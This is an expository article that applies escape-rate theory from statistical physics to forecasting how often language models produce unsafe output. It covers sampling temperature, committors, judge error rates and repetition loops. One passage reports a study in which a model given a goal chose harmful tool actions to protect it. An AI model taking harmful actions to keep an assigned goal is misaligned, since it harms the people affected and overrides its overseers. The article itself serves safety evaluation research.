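# Escape rate theory and the prediction of unsafe language model behavior

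## Escape rates in physics and text generation in language models

Escape rate theory, a part of statistical physics and probability theory, describes how long a noisy system stays near one stable state before chance carries it to another. Chemists first needed it to explain why reactions speed up so steeply with heat. Engineers face the same problem when they estimate how often a ship will capsize in random waves. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also involves chance, because it chooses each word fragment at random from a weighted list of candidates. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abusive or harmful text, and the training mostly works. But a prompt that has produced a harmless answer a thousand times may still produce a harmful one later. This raises the question of whether escape rate theory can forecast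 how often, and after how much text, a model leaves safe behavior.

### A particle in a well

A bead in a thick liquid rests at the bottom of a valley, and molecules hit it from all sides. Most of the kicks cancel out, and when they don't, the slope usually returns the bead to the bottom. But in rare cases, a run of kicks in the same direction carries it over the ridge into the next valley.

Write $q$ for the bead's position, $U(q)$ for its potential energy there, and $D$ for the strength of the noise, which for a real bead grows in proportion to the temperature of the liquid. Over a short time $dt$ the bead moves by

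$$dq = -U'(q)\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\,dW.$$

The term with $U'$ is the downhill push on the bead. The other term represents the random kicks, where $W$ is Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of such kicks. The time at which the bead first reaches the neighboring valley is called its first-passage time. It varies from run to run, so the theory describes its average and distribution.

In 1940 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Kramers published a formula for the average. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes it as

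$$\bar{\tau} \simeq \frac{2\pi\,\zeta}{\omega_{w}\,\omega_{b}}\; e^{\Delta U/D}.$$

The barrier $\Delta U$ is the height of the ridge above the valley floor. It enters the formula only through its ratio to the noise $D$, so doubling $\Delta U$ has the same effect on the exponent as halving $D$. The wait is proportional to the friction $\zeta$, because friction slows all of the bead's motion. The equation of motion above uses units in which $\zeta = 1$. This version of the formula applies to the overdamped case, where friction is so strong that the bead keeps no momentum from one instant to the next. The remaining quantities, $\omega_w$ and $\omega_b$, measure curvature. In these units, $\omega_w$ is the square root of the second derivative of $U$ at the bottom of the well, and $\omega_b$ is the square root of the absolute value of the second derivative at the top of the barrier. Smaller curvatures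 mean longer waits, because a gently curved floor gives the bead more room to wander far from the ridge and a flat ridge gives it more chance to slide back.

The reciprocal of this formula is an escape rate, the probability of escape per unit of time, and it contains the factor $e^{-\Delta U/D}$, known as the Arrhenius factor. Berglund (2011) recounts in *Kramers' law* that the chemist van 't Hoff proposed the relation for reaction rates, Arrhenius gave it a physical justification in 1889, and Eyring and Kramers later worked out the prefactor, the number that multiplies the exponential. The Arrhenius law determines how the logarithm of the wait grows as the noise shrinks, but not the prefactor, so two systems with the same barrier can still differ tenfold in how often they escape. Mathematicians did not prove the full formula in more than one dimension until 2004, and their proof concerns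 the limit of weak noise.

In more than one dimension, the lowest mountain pass replaces the ridge, and a wider pass shortens the wait for an escape. A valley can also have several passes. *Mathematical foundations of Accelerated Molecular Dynamics methods* (2018) assigns each pass its own escape rate and adds the rates to get the total. Suppose two passes have equal prefactors and barriers of 0.25 and 0.30. At $D = 0.06$ about 30% of escapes go over the higher pass, and at $D = 0.01$ fewer than 1% do. Someone who studies escapes at high noise, because they are common there, may partly be studying a pass that hardly matters at low noise.

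### The double well in numbers

Take the potential $U(q) = (q^2-1)^2/4$. Its graph looks like a rounded W, with valleys at $q=-1$ and $q=+1$ and a ridge at $q=0$. The floors have height zero and the ridge has height $1/4$, so the barrier is $1/4$. The second derivative, $3q^2-1$, equals 2 at the bottom and $-1$ at the top. With friction set to 1, Kramers' formula gives the rate

$$k = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{2\pi}\,e^{-0.25/D} \approx 0.225\,e^{-0.25/D}.$$

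The mean time to cross from one valley to the other is about 290 time units at $D = 0.06$ and about 18,500 at $D = 0.03$. Halving the noise lengthens the wait about 64-fold, even though the landscape is the same.

Farid simulated this system with 400 particles at each noise level and plotted the logarithm of the escape rate against $1/D$. The Arrhenius law predicts a straight line whose slope is minus the barrier. The fitted slope gave a barrier of 0.23, against the true 0.25. Some shortfall should be expected because the formula is exact only as the noise goes to zero. The next term in the calculation multiplies the mean wait by roughly $1 + 1.5D$, which adds about a tenth at $D = 0.06$ and less at lower noise. This makes the fitted line less steep and so lowers the estimated barrier.

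An error of 0.02 in the barrier is harmless for describing the simulated data but matters more for extrapolation. A forecast that starts from the correct wait of 290 at $D = 0.06$ and uses the fitted barrier gives a wait of about 13,000 at $D = 0.03$, instead of 18,500. At $D = 0.01$, the forecast is too short by a factor of five. The exponential that makes escape so sensitive to noise makes forecasts just as sensitive to the estimate of the barrier.

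### Why the waiting time is exponential

An average of 290 does not mean that the bead tends to leave at around time 290. Berglund sketches the argument for what happens instead. Cut time into blocks, each long enough for the bead to fall back to the bottom and lose any trace of where it was before. Each block is then a fresh attempt, with the same small probability $p$ of success. The number of blocks until the first success follows a geometric distribution with mean $1/p$, just like the number of dice throws until the first six. As the noise weakens, this turns into the exponential law

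$$P(\text{no escape by time } t) = e^{-kt}.$$

At $D = 0.06$, 10% of beads have left within the first 30 time units, 37% are still in place at time 290, and 3% remain at time 1,000. The hazard, which is the probability that a bead escapes at a given moment if it hasn't already, stays constant. A bead that has been in its valley for 1,000 time units is therefore as likely to escape in the next time unit as one that has just settled there.

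The argument requires the bead to settle much faster than it escapes. In this double well, a displaced bead returns toward the bottom in about half a time unit, the inverse of the curvature there, while escape takes 290, so the bead can settle hundreds of times before it leaves. If the noise is raised to $D = 0.25$, the formula gives a mean wait of only 12. The noise is then as strong as the barrier, and the description of a settled bead making rare, independent attempts to escape starts to fail.

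Berglund's example of a landscape with three valleys shows another weakness of averages. A particle starts in the shallowest valley and nearly always reaches the deepest one directly. On rare occasions it drops into the third valley first and stays there so long that these few runs dominate the mean. The mean can therefore be reassuringly long even when most runs escape much earlier, so anyone who cares about early escapes, as a safety evaluator usually does, needs the distribution of first-passage times.

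### When there is no energy function

Many noisy systems have no landscape at all. A force can push things around in circles, for instance, and then no function exists whose slope gives the force. In work from 1969 and 1970 the mathematicians Wentzell and Freidlin dealt with this by replacing height with cost. Suppose that without noise the system would follow the flow $\dot{q} = f(q)$. Any other path $\varphi$ needs help from the noise, and the price of that help is

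$$I(\varphi) = \frac{1}{2}\int \left|\dot{\varphi}(t) - f(\varphi(t))\right|^2 dt.$$

A path's action $I$ measures how far it departs from the noise-free motion. A path that follows that motion has zero action, and a path with action $I$ has a probability of roughly $e^{-I/2D}$. The barrier is now the smallest action of any path, of any duration, from the stable state to the edge of the region it attracts. Where an energy function exists, the least-action path out is a downhill path in reverse, and its action is exactly $2\Delta U$, which gives the same Arrhenius law as before. If one exit point requires less action than all others, escapes concentrate there as the noise weakens. This approach does not supply the prefactor, but later work has filled much of that gap. *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) extends the Eyring-Kramers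 formula, which includes the prefactor, to systems without an energy function, and *Eyring-Kramers Law for the Underdamped Langevin Process* (2025) reports proofs for a range of such models.

Text generation fits this more general setting better than it fits the bead in its valley. A text only gets longer, so the process cannot run backward, and nobody has written down an energy function whose slope drives it. The idea of a most likely path still applies, because every step a language model takes has a known probability.

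### How a language model writes

Language models handle text as tokens: words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The input at any moment is the context, which consists of the user's prompt and whatever the model has written so far. From the context the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, its logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

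$$p(y) = \frac{e^{z_y/T}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}},$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of token $y$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The number $T$ is the sampling temperature. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the network again on the longer text. This continues until the draw produces a token that marks the end of the response or the text reaches a length limit.

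A toy vocabulary of three tokens, with logits 5, 3 and 0, shows what the temperature does.

| Logit of the token | Probability at $T=2$ | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 87.6% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 25% | 11.8% | 1.8% |
| 0 | 5.7% | 0.59% | 0.0045% |

Lowering the temperature from $T=1$ to $T=0.5$ barely changes the probability of the top-scoring token, but it makes the lowest-scoring one about 130 times less likely. In the limit of zero temperature, the model always picks the top-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

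Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. With $p = 0.9$ and $T = 1$, the toy example keeps two tokens, and the one with logit 0 drops from 0.59% to exactly zero. Truncation can therefore make a rare token impossible at that step, whereas lowering the temperature only makes it less likely. The model may still produce the same unsafe content in other words.

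Each token drawn also becomes part of the context and shifts the logits of everything that follows, so an improbable token has lasting effects. Farid shows a simple case with GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. At a temperature of 0.55, its text fell into two loops of repeated phrases, stayed in each for more than a hundred tokens, and left both. On a plot, this looks much like the bead in the double well at $D = 0.06$, with long stays and quick jumps. However, a writer wants the text to leave a loop, whereas a safety evaluator wants it to stay safe.

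### Softmax as a Boltzmann distribution

The softmax formula has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution, which physicists use for a system held at a fixed temperature $T$. The probability of finding the system in a particular state is proportional to $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $E$ is the energy of that state and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. The two formulas are identical if each candidate token $y$ is a state with energy $E_y = -z_y$, where $z_y$ is the token's logit, and units are chosen so that $k_B = 1$. A high logit therefore corresponds to a low energy. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged, just as the zero point of energy has no physical effect.

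Now compare a token with the top-scoring one. If its logit lies lower by a gap $\Delta$, the ratio of the two probabilities is

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(\text{top})} = e^{-\Delta/T}.$$

This is an Arrhenius factor, with the logit gap as the barrier and the sampling temperature as the noise. The exponential law describes the bead's escape time only in the limit of weak noise, whereas the ratio holds exactly at every temperature for a single draw from a softmax.

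The mechanism is different, though, because a bead has to climb the slope through many small kicks, while a sampler can jump any logit gap in one draw. The curvatures in Kramers' formula therefore have no counterpart here. The identity also covers only one token at a time, but an unsafe response usually takes many, and the logits at each step depend on all earlier tokens. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and no fixed energy per response reproduces that product at all temperatures. Any barrier for whole responses has to come from the sum of logit gaps along a path, which is closer to Wentzell and Freidlin than to Kramers.

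### Why one in a million matters

For a language model, escape means the first time a generated text enters the set of outputs that someone has defined as unsafe. Time can be measured in tokens, responses or conversation turns. Suppose the hazard were constant at two in a billion per token. A 500-token response would then turn unsafe with a probability of about one in a million, and an ordinary test of a few thousand responses would probably find no cases.

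Users would still encounter unsafe responses even if they were very rare. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If one message in a million led to an unsafe response, there would be about 2,500 unsafe responses a day, or about 900,000 a year. The probability would have to be below four in ten billion for the expected number to fall below one a day. The volume is probably higher now, because OpenAI had a little over half a billion users when it gave that figure, and *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT.

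Counting unsafe responses directly takes many samples when they are this rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring a probability near one in 100,000 reliably may take on the order of a million sampled responses for a single prompt. Escape rate theory seems to offer a shortcut. One could raise the temperature until unsafe responses become common enough to count, fit a line to the logarithm of the rate against $1/T$, and extrapolate to the temperature in actual use. This is reasonably accurate for the double well because four conditions hold there, but any of them may fail in text generation.

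Escape rate theory requires the barrier to stay fixed. The double well keeps the same shape over time, but a language model's logits change with every token it adds. In the repetition loops that Farid studied, the gap that kept the text repeating grew with each cycle before leveling off.

An evaluator also has to know the sampling noise, and preferably control it. This is easy with a model whose weights are public but may be impossible with a commercial service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 returns an error. The random draws also may not be independent, because some Claude models now watermark their text with a statistical pattern that software can detect later. As Raschka describes the technique, a secret key and the preceding tokens together seed the pseudorandom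 numbers used to choose each token, so part of the apparent randomness is a fixed function of the recent text.

The bead's current position is enough to work out the odds of everything that comes next, regardless of how it got there. A language model meets the same condition if its state is taken to be the entire context. But that state grows with each token and never recurs, so one cannot watch the system return to it and try again. If the state is reduced to a simpler measure, such as a score for how hostile the text has become so far, two texts with the same score may be likely to continue in quite different ways.

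Finally, the constant hazard depends on settling being much faster than escape. At $D = 0.06$, the bead could settle hundreds of times before it escapes. A chatbot's reply may end after 300 tokens, before anything has settled, and its risk may be concentrated in the opening sentence or increase as the conversation goes on.

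## Defining the unsafe event, the state and the unit of time

In the double well, a ridge at $q=0$ separates the two valleys, so there is little doubt about whether the bead has escaped. Text has no such boundary, so before calculating anything, an evaluator has to decide which outputs are unsafe, what to record about a half-written response, and whether to count time in tokens, responses or something larger. A poor decision can put the final rate off by a factor of a hundred.

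### Permanent and reversible escapes

The simplest choice is to make escape permanent. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, require that once a partial text is unsafe, every continuation of it is unsafe too. They compare this to a robot's collision with an obstacle, which nothing the robot does afterward can undo. Probability theorists call such a set of outputs absorbing.

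With an absorbing event, every text that escapes has a definite first-passage time $\tau$, the position of the token that makes it unsafe. If $h_t$ is the hazard at token $t$, the probability that a response of up to $L$ tokens turns unsafe is

$$P(\tau \le L) = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{L}(1-h_t).$$

This holds whether or not the hazard is constant. A simulation can also stop at $\tau$, because no later token can change the verdict.

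An absorbing definition suits a chatbot that displays text as it writes, because the user can read dangerous instructions before the model retracts them. It also suits an agent, a model that acts through software tools, because the agent can't take back an email it has sent. It works less well where later words change the meaning of earlier ones. For example, an article may quote a racist slogan and condemn it in the next sentence. If the judge (the classifier or person that decides whether an output is unsafe) checks the text right after the slogan, the article counts as an escape.

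Models also switch between safe and unsafe behavior on their own. *Self-ReSET* (2026) describes a training method that enables reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, to correct themselves and refuse after their reasoning has turned unsafe. Other responses first refuse and then answer anyway, and the grading instructions in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) include a "partial refusal" label that covers them.

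If users never see the reasoning, a reversal before the final answer may do no harm, and a recoverable event describes the situation better. It needs two rates, $a$ for turning unsafe and $b$ for coming back. If both are constant, a text that starts out safe is unsafe at token $t$ with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+b}\left(1-e^{-(a+b)t}\right),$$

whereas the probability that it has been unsafe at some point is $1-e^{-at}$. Take $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.02$ per token. After 500 tokens, 39% of texts have been unsafe at some point, but only 4.8% are unsafe at that moment. Two evaluators could report these two figures from the same set of transcripts.

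They could even disagree about a single transcript. Suppose a user asks for a phishing email. The model agrees within the first 10 tokens, writes one fraudulent sentence in tokens 41 to 60, then uses the remaining 140 tokens to apologize and explain why it won't continue. A monitor that checks every token flags tokens 45, 52 and 53.

| What counts as an escape | Verdict | First-passage time |
|---|---|---|
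| The model agrees to help | Unsafe | Token 10 |
| Any flagged token | Unsafe | Token 45 |
| Two flagged tokens in total | Unsafe | Token 52 |
| Two flagged tokens in a row | Unsafe | Token 53 |
| The finished response contains a usable phishing email | Safe | None |
| The model is still cooperating at the end | Safe | None, after one excursion |

Most of these rules are in use. *NExT-Guard* (2026) counts a response as unsafe if the monitor triggers at any time, while *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) lets the operator choose how many harmful tokens are required. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) requires two unsafe predictions in a row. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) applies its harm judge only to finished continuations. This last rule gives a response a verdict but no first-passage time in tokens, so the natural unit of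 time is the whole response.

The estimated probability of an unsafe event also depends on the threshold that defines it. Liu and colleagues had a small model trained on children's stories continue a tale about a rhinoceros, and scored the continuations for toxicity. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 raised the estimated probability of a toxic story from 4.4 to 29 in 100,000, with the same model and prompt.

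There may be no correct threshold. The Qwen3Guard safety classifiers have a "controversial" category for borderline text, which their strict mode treats as unsafe and their loose mode as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) scores both modes against the labels in public prompt collections, using F1. This measure combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 100 is a perfect score. On one collection, Aegis, the largest classifier scores 91 in strict mode and 76 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation collection, it scores 69 in strict mode and 81 in loose mode. The two collections follow different policies on borderline prompts, so an evaluator has to choose a policy before measuring.

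### The whole context as the state

Kapoor and colleagues take the whole context as the state, which makes generation a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. This description is exact if the sampler's draws are independent. With a length limit, the possible texts form a finite tree, and the probability of an unsafe response is the sum of the probabilities of all unsafe branches. But the number of branches multiplies by tens of thousands at each step, so nobody can add them all up.

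A tree also has no loops, so generation has no return times and no stationary distribution (the long-run share of time spent in each state). Farid points out that even in a repetition loop, only the most recent tokens recur. An evaluator can still observe many escape attempts, but only by restarting from the same prompt, so the attempts come from separate responses rather than one long run.

If a model has a fixed context window and drops its oldest token whenever it adds a new one, the number of possible contexts is finite. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proves that the resulting chain has a unique stationary distribution. In the paper's toy model, with two tokens and a window of three, the chain took about 300 steps to reach this distribution at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at a temperature of 2. At 0.2, the chain had still not reached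 it after a million steps.

This result is little help with safety. The proof bounds the chain's distance from the stationary distribution, and the bound shrinks at a rate set by $\varepsilon$, the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps, where $K$ is the window length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of only 1,000 tokens, there are about $10^{4699}$ possible windows, so $\varepsilon$ is at most about $10^{-4699}$. The chain may converge much faster than the bound guarantees, but real responses end after hundreds or thousands of tokens, which may still be too soon. The stationary distribution also doesn't depend on the prompt, whereas the evaluator usually wants to know how dangerous a particular prompt is.

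In practice, people replace the full context with a projection, a smaller summary such as a toxicity score or the last 50 tokens. They then need to test whether the summary still behaves roughly like a Markov chain.

### The committor

In chemistry, one special summary of a configuration is its committor, the probability that a system starting there reaches the final state before it returns to the initial one. *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) lists "splitting probability" as another name for it. In the double well at $D = 0.06$, a bead on top of the ridge has a committor of one half because it is equally likely to reach the bottom of either valley first. A bead at $q=-0.5$, halfway from the bottom of the initial valley to the ridge, has only a 4% chance of reaching the bottom of the other valley first.

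For text, Liu and colleagues define the same quantity under the name prefix value function: the probability that a response with a given beginning ends up unsafe. There is no initial state to return to, so the competing outcome is that the response finishes safely. Write $q(s)$ for the committor of a partial text $s$. Then $q$ is 1 as soon as the text is unsafe and 0 if it ends safely. Everywhere else,

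$$q(s) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid s)\, q(s,y),$$

where $(s,y)$ is the text with token $y$ added. The committor of a text is thus the average committor of its possible continuations by one token. Its value before the first token is the probability of an unsafe response to that prompt.

A reaction coordinate is a low-dimensional measure of how far a system has moved toward the event. *Optimal reaction coordinates and kinetic rates from the projected dynamics* (2023) gives two reasons why chemists consider the committor the best one. It predicts where a configuration will end up, and a reduced model built on it preserves the rates of the original. The first reason also applies to text, because once the committor is known, nothing else about the text improves the forecast of whether it will turn unsafe. The second applies less directly, because two partial texts can both have a committor of one half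 even if the next token decides the outcome of one and the outcome of the other is decided 300 tokens later. The committor alone therefore doesn't determine when an escape happens.

*Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) disputes that the committor is the perfect reaction coordinate. *Forward Flux Sampling for rare event simulations* (2009) calls it ideal only "in some sense", because it is a complicated function of every coordinate in the system and gives little insight by itself. A more practical objection for text is that computing the committor for an empty response would already give the probability of an unsafe response, which is the quantity to be predicted.

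Kavumba and colleagues estimate the committor by having four models each write four continuations of a partial response and averaging a judge's scores for them. They then train a classifier called StreamGuard to predict that average from the partial text. This separates text that is already unsafe from text that is likely to become so. For example, a response that breaks off just after promising bomb-making steps contains nothing usable yet but has a high committor.

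Sixteen continuations give only a coarse estimate of the committor. If all sixteen are safe, it could still be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. The four models also continue the text differently, so the average differs from the committor of the model that wrote the beginning.

The review *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning* (2025) describes another way chemists learn a committor, which is to model it as an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of physical measurements. StreamGuard has almost the same form, but uses a network's internal activations instead of physical measurements. Other methods are harder to apply to language models. One in *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories* (2025) requires the system to be at equilibrium, with transitions between any two states equally frequent in both directions. Text generation can't meet that condition because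 it never removes a token.

Most evaluators use a substitute that is easier to obtain. A judge's score on the partial text needs no extra training and relates directly to the event, but it measures harm already in the text, and early in a response nearly all partial texts look equally harmless. The model's internal activations may contain earlier signs of where the response is heading, but reading them requires access to the network, and they aren't probabilities. Liu and colleagues note that a coordinate used to steer sampling only has to separate texts with different chances of becoming unsafe, so it doesn't need to be a calibrated probability. How well each substitute works has to be measured, and it can change over the course of a response.

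A coordinate that changes smoothly can also miss the token at which the model all but commits to an action. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a goal it could keep only by doing something harmful. In one version, the model first chose between two labeled options and then called a software tool, and the single-token choice predicted the tool call almost perfectly. The committor therefore jumps nearly all the way to 0 or 1 at that token, whereas the bead has to pass through every value in between.

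### Tokens, responses, turns and actions

When rates are small and constant, changing the unit of time only requires multiplication. If the risk is one in a million per 500-token response, the risk over a conversation of 20 such responses is about one in 50,000.

The conversion fails when risk is unevenly spread. Kavumba and colleagues used a benchmark of 813 unsafe responses with the unsafe sentence marked. It was the first sentence in 91% of them. The benchmark contains only unsafe responses, so it doesn't give the hazard for ordinary traffic, but it suggests that much of the risk can come at the start. If all the one-in-a-million risk lies in the first 25 tokens, a 5,000-token response has the same risk as a 500-token one, whereas the average hazard per token would predict ten times as much.

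Tokens also differ between models. If one model's vocabulary splits a passage into 500 tokens and another's splits it into 600, and the risk per passage is the same, the second model's hazard per token is a sixth lower. To compare classifiers with different vocabularies, Kavumba and colleagues had to decode the text and align all the classifiers to one model's tokens. Rates per response avoid this problem, but they depend on response length. Rates per turn also depend on earlier turns, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input.

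For agents, the most informative unit may be the decision. Jaipersaud and Creager split the probability of a harmful action into two factors:

$$P(\text{harmful action}) = P(\text{reaches a decision}) \times P(\text{chooses harm} \mid \text{decision}).$$

In the simulated office tasks, rates were low mostly because the model often never reached a decision, and less because it refused. Suppose an agent reaches the decision in 10% of runs and chooses harm in 20% of those, so it does harm in 2% of all runs. A more capable agent that reaches the decision in 90% of runs, and still chooses harm in 20% of those, would do harm in 18% of all runs. Extrapolating from the 2% rate would miss this increase.

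### Errors by the judge

Even a very accurate judge can swamp a rare event with false alarms. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes out the relation between the true rate and the apparent one. If $\theta$ is the true rate of unsafe responses, $s$ the share of them that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags, the judge will flag a fraction

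$$p = \theta s + (1-\theta) f.$$

If the true rate of unsafe responses is one in a million, and the judge catches every unsafe response but also flags one safe response in 10,000, then among a million responses it flags about 1 unsafe one and 100 safe ones. About 99% of the flags are false, and the apparent rate is about 100 times the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that raw judge scores overstate low rates and understate high ones.

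An error rate of one in 10,000 may be optimistic. The largest version of StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of a set of harmless responses chosen to resemble harmful ones. Treating the unsafe event as absorbing makes false alarms matter more, because a single one anywhere in the text marks the whole response as unsafe. If the judge checks a response after each of 20 sentences and its errors are independent, one false alarm per 10,000 checks becomes about one per 500 responses.

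False alarms also distort the escape-rate shortcut of measuring at high temperature and extrapolating to lower temperatures. Suppose the true rate falls from 1 in 100 at a temperature of 1 to 1 in a million at 0.5. Plotting the natural logarithm of the rate against $1/T$ gives a slope of $-9.2$, so the barrier is 9.2. With the judge above, the apparent rate at 0.5 is about 1 in 10,000, and the fitted barrier is only 4.6.

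The obvious remedy is to solve the equation for $\theta$, which gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p-f}{s-f}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Fiedler shows that it becomes unstable when $s-f$ is small, meaning that the judge barely distinguishes good from bad. The correction also fails in the example, where $s-f$ is a nearly perfect 0.9999, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. An estimate of $f$ that is 10% too low makes the corrected rate about 11 times too high, and one that is 10% too high makes it negative. People would have to label about 100 million safe responses to reduce the standard error of $f$ to one in a million, which is still as large as the rate itself.

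The evaluator also cannot safely use a value of $f$ measured on another model. When Fiedler had the same judge grade two models' answers to biology questions, $s-f$ was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other.

Checking the flagged responses a second time works better. If a second judge wrongly confirms only 1% of the first judge's false alarms, the 100 false flags shrink to 1, and the apparent rate is about twice the true one. But the same odd phrasing may fool both judges, and if the second confirms half of the false alarms, 50 remain. Judges from different model families may share fewer mistakes. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) used a second judge from another family and found that counting every on-topic response as harmful had overstated harm nearly fivefold. Human reviewers can also read all 101 flagged responses in the example, which is far less work than labeling a million, though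 their error rate then limits how low a rate can be measured.

Missed cases lower the estimate, and a second judge lowers it further. If two judges each catch 95% of unsafe responses and their misses are independent, both flag about 90% of them. That error is small for a rate known only to within a factor of two. The error could be much larger if rare failures look unlike the examples used to test the judge, perhaps because they are in another language or a code. The judge could then miss nearly all of them, and reviewing the responses it flagged wouldn't reveal the misses. Checking unflagged responses at random doesn't help much either, because at a true rate of one in a million and a 5% miss rate, there is only one missed case in every 20 million responses.

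### What a stated rate must specify

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a good example of a well-specified measurement. It draws 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful queries at a temperature of 1.0, and counts a response as harmful if a named judge, the fine-tuned StrongREJECT classifier, scores it at 0.75 or higher. A stated escape rate needs at least the following details:

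- The exact prompt, including any hidden instructions from the developer, or else the distribution of prompts and how the evaluator sampled from it.
- The model version and the sampler settings: temperature, top-p and top-k. For one prompt to a small Llama model, the lower bound that Nazeri and colleagues computed on the probability of harm rose from about $4\times10^{-19}$ at a temperature of 0.2 to $4\times10^{-7}$ at 1.0.
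- The length limit and the unit of time, whether tokens, responses, turns or actions.
- The event: what counts as unsafe, whether it is absorbing or recoverable, and whether the judge reads every partial text or only the finished one.
- The judge, its threshold, its rates of false alarms and missed cases, the texts used to measure those rates, and any second stage of review.

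## Computing a barrier from token probabilities

The barrier in the double well is the height of the ridge, which follows directly from the potential. A language model has no potential, but the logit gap between the top-scoring token and another token acts as a barrier to choosing the other token. These gaps give an exact escape rate in one special case, the repetition loop, in which a model writes the same phrase repeatedly. For unsafe responses, they give an exact limit at very low temperature and much weaker information at the temperatures people use.

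### Leaving a repetition loop

Suppose a model has fallen into a loop of $k$ tokens, $a_1,\dots,a_k$, and the loop token has the highest logit at every step. As long as the sampler keeps choosing the loop token, everyone knows what the text will be, so the logits at each step are fixed numbers. Every other token is an exit. If $\Delta_i(v)$ is the logit gap between the loop token $a_i$ and an exit $v$, the Arrhenius factors of all the exits at step $i$ add up to

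$$S_i(T)=\sum_{v\neq a_i}\exp\!\big(-\Delta_i(v)/T\big).$$

From the softmax formula, Farid derives that the model stays in the loop at that step with probability $1/(1+S_i)$. The probability of leaving during one full cycle is therefore

$$r(T)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1+S_i(T)}.$$

In a loop of three tokens with one rival at each step and logit gaps of 3, 5 and 5, the model leaves the loop in 6.0% of cycles at $T=1$. The Arrhenius factor of the smallest gap alone is 5.0%. At $T=0.5$ the two figures are 0.256% and 0.248%. As the temperature falls, the step with the smallest gap accounts for nearly all exits.

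Farid's Proposition 1 states this in general. If $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap anywhere in the cycle and $m$ is the number of exits that have it, then

$$r(T)=m\,e^{-\Delta_{\min}/T}\,(1+o(1))\quad\text{as }T\to 0,$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a correction that vanishes in the limit. At every temperature, $r(T)$ is also at most the sum of all the $S_i$. The number of cheapest exits plays the part that the curvatures play in Kramers' formula.

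### The test on GPT-2 and Pythia

Farid tested the proposition on GPT-2 and on Pythia-160M, another small open model. Each model continued 40 short, neutral sentence openings for 320 tokens with greedy decoding, and 37 of its 40 continuations ended in a loop. The median loop was about 22 tokens long. One greedy run gives the escape probability at any temperature, because the temperature only rescales the logits along the loop. Farid computed it at 30 temperatures, fitted a line to $\ln r$ against $1/T$ where $r$ was below 1%, and compared the slope with the smallest gap. The fit leaves out loops that were still easy to escape at the lowest temperature. The correlation was 0.997 in both models, and the median difference was 6.9% for 22 GPT-2 loops and 5.7% for 21 Pythia loops.

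The correlation of 0.997 is partly built in, because the escape probabilities and the gaps come from the same logits. The fit shows that the low-temperature formula is already accurate when escape has a probability of up to about 1% per cycle, but it isn't evidence of an empirical law that could have failed to hold for language models. In a separate check with real samples, Farid took four loops in each model, drew 128 continuations at each of two temperatures, and counted how many were still looping after one, two and four cycles. The fractions still looping were within 0.07 of the computed probabilities, about the difference expected from chance.

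The fitted barriers also tend to be slightly too high. For twelve GPT-2 loops that Farid plots, the slope is 5% to 12% larger than the smallest gap. The slope is an average of the gaps for all exits, weighted by how much each exit contributes, and exits with larger gaps still contribute a little at the temperatures in the fit.

At higher temperatures the average moves much further. Farid computed the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving a given number of cycles, which is around 0.5 for these models. Using only the smallest gap gives a temperature 37% too high for GPT-2 and 39% too high for Pythia. When Farid instead fitted both the barrier and the number of exits, the barriers were 7.0 for GPT-2 and 9.0 for Pythia. The gaps in the actual loops grow with repetition and level off at medians of 4.2 and 3.6. The fitted number of exits for Pythia was about 6.6 million, but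 a 22-token loop with a vocabulary of 50,000 has at most 1.1 million. So a barrier fitted at ordinary temperatures can be about twice the real one, and the fitted prefactor may not match the number of exits.

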